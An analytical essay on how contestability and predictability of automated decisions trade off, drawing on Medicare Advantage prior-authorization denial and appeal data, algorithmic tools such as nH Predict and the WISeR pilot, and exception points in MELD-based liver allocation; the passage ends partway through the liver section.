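# Contestability and predictability of AI decisions in healthcare, finance and automated driving

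## What contestability and predictability mean, and how they can conflict

Banks, insurers, hospitals, stock exchanges and carmakers use automated systems to make decisions, or to prepare them for a person to make. A decision system is contestable if people can challenge its decisions, have them reviewed, and get wrong ones changed. Predictability is the degree to which people can know in advance how and when a system will decide, and whether the decision will stand. Most people want both, but increasing one sometimes reduces the other.

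*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes a first-time buyer, Aisha, whose bank rejects her mortgage application because its automated system calculates that her debt is too high for her income. That figure could be wrong, for example because a clerk mistyped it or the bank's data are old. Suppose she objects, and a loan officer corrects the figure, finds her still slightly over the limit, and approves her anyway because she has a steady job. An applicant with identical figures who never objected would still be rejected, so people can no longer tell from the bank's rule who will get a mortgage.

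### Contestability, recourse and justification

A challenge is any act of disputing an automated decision. A person can appeal the decision, dispute the data or request an exception, and in each case they are asking for a review by a person or body able to change the decision. An override is also a challenge, but it takes effect at once because a person replaces the system's decision with their own.

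The philosophers Huang and Grote begin with the purpose of explaining an automated decision. Some explanations serve justification, meaning they help to show that, for example, a bank should be using a model at all. The model's use concerns everyone it might be used to assess, and the people who build and run it have to justify that use, which they do by pointing to its track record. Other explanations serve recourse, meaning they show a person what they can change about their own situation to get a different decision in future. For example, a rejected job applicant might learn that one more internship would have brought an interview. Contestability, by contrast, concerns a decision already made. An applicant who contests a rejection wants it undone and has to find the mistake in it.

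A person who seeks recourse assumes that the refusal was correct and the advice is honest, whereas a person who contests a decision suspects that something went wrong and faces an institution that may lose money or reputation if it did. They also need different information. If a rejected job applicant learns that a white applicant with the same CV would have had an interview, that is useless as advice but gives them very strong grounds for complaint.

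Huang and Grote define contestability narrowly, as giving a person information on which to base a demand that a decision be revoked. For simplicity, they also assume that the machine decides alone and that the person affected is a layperson. They exclude cases where a doctor decides with a model's advice, because the patient would then also need to know how the doctor assessed the advice. A clinician or driver, who can act directly, needs authority and time as well as information.

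The triggering standard is what a challenger must show to obtain a review, and the overturn standard is what they must show to have the decision reversed. Huang and Grote tie contestability to the triggering standard and treat evidence as good enough if it shows a serious possibility of error. If an institution sets a low triggering standard and a high overturn standard, it will spend time on reviews while most of its decisions stand. A person's result may depend mostly on whether they can get a review at all when reviews are hard to obtain but decisions are easily reversed.

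The overturn rate is the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers reverse, which can differ from the error rate of all decisions. If a system refuses 1,000 people, 20 appeal and 15 win, the overturn rate is 75 per cent, but the number of mistakes among the 980 refusals that were not appealed is still unknown.

Even the triggering standard can be hard to meet. A common aid is the counterfactual explanation, which states how the output would change if some input were different. For example, it might say that an application would have been approved if the applicant's income were $5,000 higher. Many such statements are true of any one refusal, and the institution can pick the ones that suit it. To address this, Huang and Grote would let people ask the model their own what-if questions, with a case worker to help. Although their proposal is meant to help challengers, it would cap the number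 of questions for reasons unrelated to stability, since enough answers might allow someone to reconstruct the model or infer private information.

### Four meanings of predictability

People who complain that challenges make a system unpredictable may be worried about quite different things.

Reliability is how consistently a system performs its task correctly under the conditions it was designed for. A reliable system still makes mistakes. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that is right perhaps 95 per cent of the time. It predicts chronic fatigue for a patient named Yaojun because he is vegan and vegan diets tend to contain less iron. Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so he has good grounds to object. But a doctor who overrides a correct prediction on a hunch makes the results worse.

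With a yes-or-no prediction one can work out how good the doctors have to be. Out of 1,000 predictions, 50 are wrong. If doctors reverse 100 predictions and 40 of those were wrong, they repair 40 and spoil 60, and accuracy falls from 95 to 93 per cent. Overrides raise accuracy only when more than half of them hit a real error; someone picking at random would hit one time in 20. (This counts all errors alike, and a missed disease may matter far more than a false alarm.)

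**Like treatment of like cases.** Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 submissions to a 2019 Australian government consultation on ethical principles for AI. In one, National Australia Bank warned that when a human remakes a contested decision, the result may be biased and not reproducible. Two borrowers with the same file could get different decisions because one reviewer is lenient and the other strict. The risk depends on how the decision is reviewed, though. If Aisha's bank corrects her record and runs her application through the same system again, as Huang and Grote suggest, she gets the same decision as anyone else with her correct figures.

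**Timely decisions.** In the same consultation, a University of New South Wales group on defence and security technology asked whether a flurry of objections would hold up decisions. For example, a patient who needs prior authorization (an insurer's approval before treatment begins) may wait longer because reviewers are busy with other people's appeals.

**Finality** is the point after which nobody can reverse a decision or transaction. An investor who buys shares and resells them ten minutes later can be left owing shares they don't have if the exchange then cancels the purchase.

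Improving one of these can worsen another. A strict deadline for appeals gives finality but leaves some wrong decisions permanently in place. A second reviewer on every appeal may improve consistency but also make everyone wait longer. Saying that challenges harm "stability" is therefore not very useful without specifying which of the four they harm.

### When people challenge, and what they challenge

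*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) sorts earlier research by whether it covers challenges after a system has acted, objections before it acts, or the system's whole life. There is also a period, often short, when a decision is already taking effect but a person can still step in. A person may dispute a single decision or the system that produces all of them.

| | One decision | The system |
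|---|---|---|
| Before the decision takes effect | An applicant corrects the record that the bank is about to use | Affected people object to design choices while developers are still building |
| While it takes effect | A driver takes the wheel | An operator switches the system off for everyone |
| Afterwards | A borrower appeals against a refusal | An auditor examines a year of refusals for discrimination |

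Early challenges usually reduce predictability least, since nobody has yet made plans around the decision. For wrong records, Huang and Grote prefer an early check in which the bank shows applicants the data it holds on them and asks whether it is right. Objections to a whole system are harder to bring early. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a new technology is easy to change, but by the time people can see its effects, changing it is hard.

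Who is affected by a successful challenge depends on what is challenged. The Australian draft principle covered challenges to the "use or output" of an algorithm. According to Lyons and colleagues, many submitters wanted to add the training data, the decision rules, the role of any human decision-maker, and effects on whole groups. Several noted that individuals would struggle to dispute these things because they can hardly see them, and some proposed class actions. If Aisha wins an appeal, her own position changes, but if she persuades the bank that its debt limit is unfair, the limit changes for everybody, including people who had arranged their finances to fit the old one.

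Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, treat both results as success. They also set out contestability formally. Let *A* be the system, *S* the set of people with a stake in it, *d* = *A*(*x*) its decision on an input *x*, and *C* the set of available challenges. Leaving out the term for explanations, the system is contestable when

∀ *s* ∈ *S*, ∃ *x*, ∃ *c* ∈ *C* : φ(*c*, *d*, *A*) = True

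where φ is true if the challenge *c* either corrects *d* or brings a change to *A*, such as a new model, revised data or an audit. Read literally, the condition is weak: each person needs only one possible decision that they could challenge with success, so a system whose operators ignore nearly every complaint can pass. Moreira and colleagues partly make up for this elsewhere. They ask that explanations of every decision give every stakeholder something to act on, and their overall measure includes the success rate of the least successful stakeholder. Even that rate is hard to read, since lenient reviewers raise it as surely as fair ones do.

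### The latency limit

Some systems act faster than a person can object. Moreira and colleagues call this the latency constraint, and give trading bots and autonomous weapons as examples. Unless a person can notice a decision, judge it and act before it takes effect, they can only challenge it afterwards. Moreira and colleagues concede that their framework does not fully deal with such systems, and point to audits after the event.

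Yet their criteria also include immediate human override for high-stakes systems, such as those in healthcare and autonomous vehicles. Whether these positions are compatible depends more on the task than on the industry. A radiologist usually has time to disagree with a model's reading of an X-ray. A driver may have several seconds to reject a lane change but almost no time to reject an emergency stop, even if the car's override control works well.

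An audit also does not replace the lost chance to object. It may lead to compensation or a better system, but nobody can recall a shot from an autonomous weapon. An exchange can cancel a trade, but people who relied on the trade in the meantime then bear the cost, so the problem shifts from the lack of time to object to when a trade should become final. The remaining chance to object is before the fast system acts, when people can dispute the rules it will follow.

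### Settled rules and the right to argue

The conflict is much older than computers. The "rule of law" is the ideal that people in authority use their power within established public rules rather than as they please. Waldron observes in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011) that legal philosophers have mostly described this ideal in terms of the form of the rules, while ordinary people who demand it tend to mean courts and fair procedures.

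Waldron bases the formal side on a list by Lon Fuller, a twentieth-century legal philosopher. Rules should be general, public, prospective (no punishment under a rule made later), intelligible, consistent, practicable and stable, and officials should follow them. Waldron adds a procedural list. Before a government imposes a penalty or serious loss on someone, that person should have a hearing before an impartial tribunal, a lawyer, the chance to present evidence and argue about what the rules mean, reasons for the decision, and some right of appeal.

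The case for certainty is strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016, revised June 2026) traces it through several thinkers. John Locke objected in 1689 to living under rulers whose wishes nobody could know until they acted on them. The economist Friedrich Hayek held that rules fixed in advance let people foresee how the state will use force and plan their lives around it. Tom Bingham, a British judge, added that no one would choose to do business involving large sums where the parties' rights were undecided. If officials keep departing from the rules, people are not only disappointed but also stop forming expectations and plan less.

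Courts also have to bring disputes to an end. The philosopher Joseph Raz, whom Waldron quotes, describes courts as bodies that must apply existing rules but whose decisions are "binding even when wrong". Waldron objects that this describes only the output, so a secret commission that never heard the accused would fit the description.

Waldron argues that applying a rule to a person differs from deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, because a person has a view of the matter and can explain themselves. Respecting this means giving them a chance to argue. In court, the parties argue about the facts and about what the law already is, asking the judge to read one rule in light of the others. The answer stays open until the judge rules, so this procedure makes the law less certain. But certainty also shows respect, because Fuller's principles treat people as agents who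 can understand rules and govern their own conduct. Waldron sees dignity in both certainty and the chance to argue, and calls the tension between them "largely unavoidable". He says the tension is less severe because law contains standards such as "reasonable" alongside rigid rules, and people can often work out for themselves what a standard requires of them.

Waldron's argument carries over only partly to automated decisions. He writes about governments, and a private lender owes a refused applicant a hearing only where a law says so, as European data-protection law does for certain automated decisions. More importantly, the uncertainty he describes comes mainly from argument about what the rules mean, and a dispute about facts doesn't change the rule. Other applicants can still rely on the debt limit after Aisha's bank corrects her debt figure, but not after the loan officer makes an exception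 for a steady job. On this reading, factual disputes take time but don't make the rule less predictable, so an institution can be generous in allowing them. The difficult choices concern exceptions and the rule itself.

Predictable rules also help people who challenge a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that making a case at a hearing is difficult if the rules are secret, indeterminate or constantly changing. For example, a borrower who does not know a bank's debt limit cannot show that the bank misapplied it.

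### Whether challenges can make a system more predictable

Defenders of contestability answer the worry about stability by arguing that challenges expose errors, and that a system with fewer hidden errors is easier to rely on. In the Australian consultation, a working group at Monash University argued that without contestability, failing systems can go undetected for long periods. Moreira and colleagues argue that an organisation that studies which decisions people dispute can find blind spots in a model's design that no single complaint would reveal.

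The reply is plausible, but only if somebody collects the complaints and acts on them. Moreira and colleagues give an illustrative case in which clinicians can escalate disagreements with a hospital's system for reading chest X-rays, but nobody systematically uses their feedback to improve the model. The complaints also have to come from roughly the places where the errors occur. Submissions to the Australian consultation noted that some people lack the money, time or education to contest decisions, so an organisation that learns only from challenges may correct the errors that affect confident and well-advised people and miss the rest. Each correction also changes how the system decides, which makes it slightly less predictable for anyone who had learned its old behaviour.

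The consultation cannot establish how large these effects are. The respondents were mostly academics and companies, who gave opinions about what would happen. They did not base their fears of clogged decision-making or hopes of earlier detection on counts of actual challenges.

The procedure for contesting a decision can also be more or less predictable. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* summarises work by the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, who distinguish a contestation rule from a contestation standard. Under a rule, legislators or regulators specify beforehand who must receive notice, how to complain, and the deadlines for complaint and answer. For example, if a bank must accept objections for 30 days and answer each within another 30, a refused applicant can contest the decision and both sides know the latest date for an answer. A standard grants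 only a right to contest and leaves these details to later decision-makers. It can adapt to unforeseen cases, but neither side knows at the outset how long a dispute will last.

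## Insurance approval of medical care: denials and appeals in Medicare

Medicare is the US federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 or over and for some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. More than half of enrollees have instead joined Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer to cover them.

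Medicare Advantage insurers routinely require prior authorization, which means that they must approve certain services before treatment starts. To order chemotherapy or a stay in a nursing facility, for example, a doctor sends the insurer a request with the patient's records. The insurer then approves the request in full, approves part of it or denies it. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the US health-policy research organisation KFF, reports that 99 per cent of enrollees need approval for at least some services, mostly expensive ones.

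Insurers require prior approval to avoid paying for unnecessary care, and sometimes that works. Traditional Medicare requires it for only a short list of services, and KFF reports that the program's approval scheme for non-emergency ambulance trips saved about $650 million over four years. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prior authorization*, a Medicare Advantage insurer may require prior approval for basic benefits only to confirm a diagnosis or other medical criteria, or to ensure the care is medically necessary. Since 2024, the insurer's criteria may not be more restrictive than those of traditional Medicare. In principle, a doctor who knows the criteria can therefore predict the decision.

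### Where algorithms enter

Software can compare a request with the coverage criteria and either approve it at once or pass it to a clinician. It can also predict how much care a patient will need. The best-known example is nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which belongs to the insurer UnitedHealth Group. It compares a patient with records of earlier patients and estimates how many days of care they will need after leaving hospital. Such a tool can influence a denial without issuing one, because a reviewer who sees a predicted discharge on day 14 may start looking that day for reasons to stop paying.

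Traditional Medicare has begun to use similar technology. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, started a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Under the pilot, technology companies use AI to help review requests for services that CMS considers prone to fraud or misuse.

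Lawmakers and regulators have mostly tried to keep a person in charge of denials. According to a law firm's account on Mondaq, a 2024 federal rule prohibits using AI as the sole basis for denying coverage, as do state laws in Maryland and Nebraska. Arizona goes further and requires medical directors to exercise independent judgment on each denial. CMS also proposed specific guardrails for AI in Medicare Advantage, but announced in its *Contract Year 2026 Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage Program* (2025) that it would not finalise them.

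The national statistics on denials cover insurers' first decisions and don't separate those that involved software from those that didn't. A bill in Congress would make insurers report this distinction.

### The steps of an appeal

Medicare's procedure is close to what Kaminski and Urban call a contestation rule, because regulators set most of the deadlines in advance. *Grievances, Organization Determinations and Appeals*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the order of the steps.

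| Step | Who decides | Deadline for care not yet given |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | The insurer | 7 days, or 72 hours if urgent |
| Reconsideration | The insurer again, using a different reviewer | The patient has about two months to ask; the insurer then has 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent |
| Independent review | An outside body working for Medicare | 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent |
| Hearing | An administrative law judge | The patient must ask within 60 days |
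| Further review | The Medicare Appeals Council | The patient must ask within 60 days |
| Lawsuit | A federal court | The patient must sue within 60 days |

A request is urgent if the ordinary wait could seriously endanger the patient's life, health or ability to recover. The seven-day limit took effect in 2026. Insurers previously had 14 days, and still do for services that don't require prior authorization, according to CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Contract Year 2026 Policy and Technical Changes* (2025). Under the same rules, a missed deadline counts as a denial, which the patient can appeal.

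A patient, or a doctor acting for them, can make the insurer reconsider a denial just by asking in time, without showing a serious possibility of error. If the insurer upholds its denial, it must send the case to an independent reviewer without being asked. To reach a judge, the patient has to appeal again, and the amount in dispute must be above a minimum.

Patients whose care is about to end can also use a fast-track appeal. If an insurer decides to stop paying for a nursing-facility stay, the patient receives at least two days' notice and can appeal directly to an independent reviewer. A tool that predicts length of stay matters most in these cases, and the patient has very little time to find a doctor who will dispute the end date.

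### How often patients appeal and win

Medicare Advantage insurers made 52.8 million prior authorization decisions in 2024. KFF found that they approved 48.7 million requests in full and denied 4.1 million (7.7 per cent) wholly or in part. A partial denial might allow ten therapy sessions when the doctor asked for 14. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of the denials, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the decisions under appeal. In round numbers:

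4.1 million × 0.115 ≈ 470,000 appeals

470,000 × 0.807 ≈ 380,000 reversals

380,000 ÷ 4.1 million ≈ 9 per cent of denials

If patients appealed every denial, insurers would handle 4.1 million appeals, almost nine times the actual number. That would still be only one appeal for every 13 first decisions. But appeals take more work, because a new reviewer has to read the file, while software can approve a simple request in seconds.

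The overturn rate of 80.7 per cent covers only the denials that were appealed. Nobody reviewed the other 3.6 million, so the error rate for all denials is unknown. If every appeal decision was correct, the error rate lies between 9 per cent, if all the unappealed denials were right, and about 98 per cent, if they were all mistaken.

Even the 9 per cent is open to argument, because an insurer may deny a request when a scan is missing from the file and approve it on appeal once the doctor sends the scan. In that case, the first reviewer judged the file correctly, although the patient qualified for the care. KFF gives missing documents as a possible reason for the high overturn rate, but the insurers' data don't include the reasons for reversals.

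The share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5 per cent in 2019 to 11.5 per cent in 2024, yet insurers reversed more than eight in ten of the appealed denials every year. If the extra appeals had been much weaker, the overturn rate should have fallen. This is some evidence that unappealed denials are not much more likely to be correct than appealed ones, as they would be if people appealed mainly the most clearly wrong denials. The evidence is only suggestive, because the mix of patients and services may also have changed.

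Prior authorization does not always lead to high overturn rates. In traditional Medicare in 2022, reviewers denied 27.6 per cent of requests, a far larger share than private insurers did, but only 28.7 per cent of first-level appeals succeeded. These rates are not directly comparable with those of private insurers because traditional Medicare reviews different services, several of which are often cosmetic. Among private insurers, the overturn rate ranged from 51.0 per cent at Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals, to 95.5 per cent at Centene.

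### Why the 2025 figures are not comparable

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, published in August 2026, gives figures for 2025 that look quite different. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 per cent of standard requests and reversed 67 per cent of the denials that people appealed. These figures do not establish that denials rose by half in a year or that appeals became harder to win.

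The 2024 figures come from counts that all Medicare Advantage insurers had to send to CMS. For 2025, KFF collected percentages from the websites of six large insurers, whose reports covered 69 per cent of enrollees. Those insurers reported urgent requests separately. They didn't have to publish the number of requests behind each percentage, so KFF weighted the percentages by enrollment.

The choice of weights matters because insurers that require approval more often tend to deny a smaller share of requests. In 2024 UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per enrollee and denied 12.8 per cent, while Elevance received 3.0 and denied 4.2 per cent. If two such insurers had 100 enrollees each, the first would deny about 13 of 100 requests and the second about 13 of 300. Their joint denial rate would be just over 6 per cent weighted by requests, but 8.5 per cent weighted by enrollment. The same problem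 affects the overturn rate, which should ideally be weighted by the number of appeals.

In the 2025 data, insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47 per cent in Medicaid managed care (private plans in the public programme for people on low incomes) and 43 per cent in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. Only Medicare Advantage automatically sends every upheld denial to an independent reviewer. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that this makes insurers review the first appeal more carefully. If so, independent review influences many cases that never reach it. Differences in age and health between the three groups of patients might also explain part of the gap.

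### Care after a hospital stay

National averages hide large differences between kinds of care. The inspector general's office at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) examined requests from June 2024 at 19 Medicare Advantage insurers for care after a hospital stay. It published the results in June 2026 in two reports, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* and *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. The percentages below appear together in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), and the last column is calculated from them.

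| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed | Reversals per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 84 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 72 |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 21 |

Long-term care hospitals treat people with several serious conditions, and rehabilitation facilities treat people recovering from conditions such as strokes. Skilled nursing facilities provide shorter-term nursing care and therapy. The overturn rate is highest for skilled nursing facilities, but appeals change the outcome of a far larger share of requests for the other two. The overturn rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how often appeals change outcomes.

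HHS OIG found that naviHealth handled half of all requests for skilled nursing and denied 14 per cent of those it handled. Insurers that processed requests themselves denied 11 per cent, and other contractors denied 9 per cent. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. In *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, LeadingAge, an association of providers of care for older people, interprets the 97 per cent as how often naviHealth's algorithms or AI tools get decisions wrong.

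That goes too far. Most patients did not appeal, so the rate for all of naviHealth's denials is unknown. The inspector general also studied decisions about admission, whereas nH Predict estimates how long care should last, and the published findings don't attribute the denials to an algorithm. The 97 per cent figure does show that the insurers hardly ever stood by a naviHealth denial when someone appealed, which is a serious failing in the first review, whatever the cause.

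In November 2023 the families of two dead enrollees sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). They alleged that the company had used a tool called nH Predict to cut off care that doctors considered necessary, and that the tool had a 90 per cent error rate, a figure they took from reversals on appeal. UnitedHealth answered that the tool guides care and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but let the families pursue a claim for breach of contract. That claim concerns who made the decisions, because UnitedHealth's insurance documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make them. The families can therefore argue it without proving how accurate nH Predict is.

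AHIP, the insurers' trade association, rejects the criticism of its members. In a statement reported in Becker's *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*, it said that denials can result from missing documents, out-of-network providers or services that aren't covered, and that reversals often follow when a doctor's office supplies what was missing. It also cited an earlier estimate by the inspector general that Medicare had paid rehabilitation facilities $5.7 billion for unreasonable or unnecessary care.

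Both points have some merit, and they fit the rehabilitation figures reasonably well, since insurers upheld more than half of the appealed denials. Missing paperwork is less convincing as a full explanation for skilled nursing. If 95 per cent of appealed denials are overturned once the file is complete, insurers could ask for the missing documents before denying the request. Missing paperwork also doesn't explain why insurers' denial rates for skilled nursing ranged from 0.4 to 23 per cent, unless some insurers deal with much less careful doctors or very different patients.

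A less flattering explanation, which KFF points out, is that an insurer may expect few appeals and prefer to give way in those it receives, because losing before the independent reviewer lowers its public quality rating. Patients don't appeal 82 of every 100 skilled nursing denials. At $16,000 per stay, the average cost to traditional Medicare in 2023, the insurer avoids up to $1.3 million in nursing-facility bills on those 82 denials, less whatever it spends on other care for the same patients. This gives insurers a financial incentive to deny stays, though it doesn't prove that any insurer acts on it. The incentive shrinks as more patients appeal.

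### The WISeR pilot

Patients in traditional Medicare were used to getting most treatments without prior approval. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes the case of Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for an injection to treat back pain. When he arrived in February 2026, he learned that he now needed approval. He had to return about a month later for the injection, and the two trips took ten hours of driving. His clinic then wanted him to come a third time to fill in a form about how he felt.

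Curry had not received a final denial, so he had nothing to appeal. The new check made his treatment less predictable. His case doesn't show how common such delays are, or whether the fault lay with the AI or with a clinic still learning the procedure.

Better evidence has been hard to get. On 25 March 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS for records on the pilot's design, safeguards and performance, after an earlier request had allegedly gone unanswered. According to Mondaq, the group alleges that approval rates in Texas are far below the roughly 92 per cent in Medicare Advantage. That comparison favours the critics, because CMS chose services for the pilot that it already suspected were overused, and the older prior authorization schemes in traditional Medicare approved only about 77 per cent of requests in 2024.

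The group's complaint about money is harder to dismiss, because the technology companies can collect up to 20 per cent of the savings associated with denied claims and so gain when a denial stands. CMS replies that licensed clinicians decide every recommendation not to pay. The strength of that safeguard depends on how long the clinicians spend on each file and how often they disagree with the software. The lawsuit seeks this sort of information.

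### Whether appeals cause the uncertainty

Appeals do little to make Medicare's decisions unstable. The 380,000 reversals in 2024 changed 0.7 per cent of all decisions. For most patients, the uncertainty was whether the insurer would approve the first request.

UnitedHealth's denials of skilled nursing care are a counterexample to the claim that challenges undermine stability. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that the company reversed 99.7 per cent of the denials that were appealed. A patient could therefore be almost certain of winning an appeal, though they could hardly know in advance whether the company would deny the request.

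HHS OIG found that insurers reversed 43 per cent of rehabilitation denials overall, with rates ranging from 14 to 86 per cent between insurers. A patient who appeals against such a denial faces real uncertainty. But the insurers' own standards seem to differ widely, and removing the appeal would leave that inconsistency in place and make it harder to see.

As with Aisha's mortgage, two people with identical cases can get different results because only one of them appealed. An insurer could remove most of this inequality by approving from the start the kinds of requests it nearly always approves on appeal.

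Initial denials delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average, and many patients pay a daily charge while they wait in the hospital. Part of the delay is the time taken by the appeal, which is needed only because of the denial. Across all Medicare Advantage services, the median response time for standard requests was about one day in 2025, which KFF attributes partly to automation. The median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and insurers don't have to publish how often they miss the deadline.

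Several companies and volunteers now offer software that drafts an appeal letter from a denial notice and a patient's records. If writing an appeal takes two minutes instead of an afternoon, many more people may appeal. There is little evidence that this has happened yet. Patients and providers appealed 11.7 per cent of denials in 2023 and 11.5 per cent in 2024, when general-purpose chatbots were already widely available. The number of appeals rose from roughly 370,000 to 470,000, but only because insurers issued over a quarter more denials. The 2025 data do not show whether the share has changed, because insurers were not required to publish how many appeals they received.

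Whether a large number of such letters would do harm depends on their content. If AHIP is right that missing records explain many reversals, software that finds and attaches the right record would help both insurers and patients. It would help even more if doctors used it for the original request. A fluent letter with no new facts would only take up a reviewer's time and lengthen the queue.

Insurers can also reduce appeals by requiring prior authorization less often. AHIP and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association reported in April 2026 that health plans had cut prior authorizations by 11 per cent since June 2025. Some insurers exempt doctors whose requests they nearly always approve, which is called gold carding. Massachusetts has banned prior authorization in its private insurance market for some services with high approval rates. These measures make treatment more predictable and preserve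 the right to appeal, but insurers lose whatever the checks would have saved.

### When an approval becomes final

A patient also needs to know that an approval will last. CMS found that some insurers had been withdrawing approval for hospital admissions during the stay, or reclassifying the patient from inpatient to outpatient. In the typical case CMS describes, a doctor admits a patient and the hospital notifies the insurer. The insurer follows the medical records and then tells the hospital that the patient doesn't meet the criteria for inpatient admission. Often the patient learns of the change only when a bill arrives with outpatient charges.

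Many of these patients could not appeal either. Some insurers argued that the appeal rules covered only decisions made before treatment or after a claim for payment. Others treated the refusal as a contractual dispute with the hospital. CMS rejected both positions in its 2025 rule, which clarifies that patients can appeal a refusal to provide or pay for care, whether it is made before, during or after treatment.

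Under the same rule, an insurer that has approved a service may not later deny coverage for lack of medical necessity. It may reopen the approval only for good cause, or if there is reliable evidence of fraud or similar fault. The rule is stricter for hospital admissions, because clinical information that the insurer obtains after approving the admission cannot count as new evidence that would give it good cause. In CMS's summary, insurers may reopen an approved admission only for obvious error or fraud.

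Suppose an insurer approves the admission of a woman with chest pain whose doctor suspects a heart attack. Tests the next morning show that her heart is fine. The insurer can't use those results to argue that she never needed to be an inpatient. CMS's reason, quoted by the consultancy Norwood, is that patients and providers reasonably rely on an approval when they go ahead with care. As a result, insurers will pay for some admissions that look unnecessary in hindsight.

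Medicare Advantage decisions are therefore final mostly when they favor the patient. An approval binds the insurer almost immediately, while the patient can appeal a denial through several levels. For the patient, the right to challenge a decision doesn't conflict with the security of a settled one, because the right applies to denials and the security to approvals.

The protection has gaps. It begins only when the insurer gives approval, and a hospital that only notifies the insurer of an admission may not have received approval. The strict limit on later evidence covers only hospital admissions, so an insurer may still be able to reopen an approval for other services when new and material evidence appears. An insurer that has approved an admission can also review during the stay whether the patient needs further care, though it must now give notice of a refusal and allow an appeal.

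## Liver allocation: exceptions to a priority score

Donated livers are scarce, so if doctors win a higher place on the waiting list for one patient, everyone that patient overtakes has to wait for a later liver, and some may die before one arrives. By contrast, when an insurer reverses a denial, no other patient directly loses treatment.

In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for matching donated organs with patients. For each donated liver, a computer ranks compatible patients, mainly by medical urgency and distance from the donor's hospital. For most adults, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) score measures urgency.

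### How MELD ranks patients

MELD estimates how likely a patient is to die within about three months without a transplant. Scores run from 6 to 40, and a higher score means greater urgency. The original version, which *Benefit in liver transplantation* describes, used three blood tests: bilirubin (a waste product that a failing liver doesn't clear), creatinine (a sign of how well the kidneys work) and INR (how slowly the blood clots). OPTN added sodium in 2016. The current version, MELD 3.0, also includes sex and albumin, a protein that the liver makes:

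MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 (137 − sodium) − 0.24 (137 − sodium) ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 ln(INR) + 11.14 ln(creatinine) + 1.85 (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 (3.5 − albumin) ln(creatinine) + 6

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The calculation also caps extreme test results and rounds the score to a whole number.

MELD is a formula, not machine learning. Researchers estimated its weights from the records of past patients, and the weights stay the same until OPTN adopts a new version. Anyone with the test results can work out the score on a calculator, so MELD is highly predictable. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of American organ scores, counts the fixed weights as a weakness because MELD's accuracy has declined over time. It also objects that the 1.33 points for women lack a biological justification. Defenders of the points reply that women tend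 to have less muscle and therefore lower creatinine, so the older formula underestimated their risk. Women received the points without having to apply, and the order of the whole list changed at once.

### What the score misses

The most important gap concerns hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common liver cancer. Suppose a man has a small tumour but his liver still works well. His bilirubin and creatinine are 1.0, his INR is 1.1, and his sodium and albumin are normal, so his score is 9.09 ln(1.1) + 6 ≈ 6.9, which rounds to 7, almost the lowest possible. The score accurately reflects his liver function, but the tumour may grow until a transplant can no longer save him. *Fair is fair*, an article on liver allocation, gives this risk as the reason for awarding such patients exception points, which replace the calculated score with a higher one.

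Other gaps are harder to judge. When ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, stops responding to treatment, about half of patients die within a year. Yet in its guidance to reviewers, OPTN (2020) recommended no exception for typical cases, because the evidence for one was inadequate. Many of these patients have low sodium, so the 2016 change to the formula had already raised their scores. Improving the formula in this way helps everyone with the same test results, including patients whose doctors don't ask for an exception.

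### How doctors request an exception

A patient's transplant centre can request an exception if the score understates how urgently the patient needs a liver. OPTN's policy sets standard criteria for some diagnoses, including many liver cancers. If the centre's data meet them, the computer grants the exception automatically. For other requests, the centre proposes a score and explains its reasons to the National Liver Review Board. According to OPTN's *Updates to National Liver Review Board Guidance and Further Alignment with LI-RADS*, reviewers use published guidance to decide whether to approve the request.

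Under the policy text in OPTN (2021), the patient receives the requested score if the board hasn't decided within 21 days. In Medicare, a missed deadline counts as a denial. OPTN's rule protects the patient from slow reviewers but disadvantages other people on the list, who take no part in the review.

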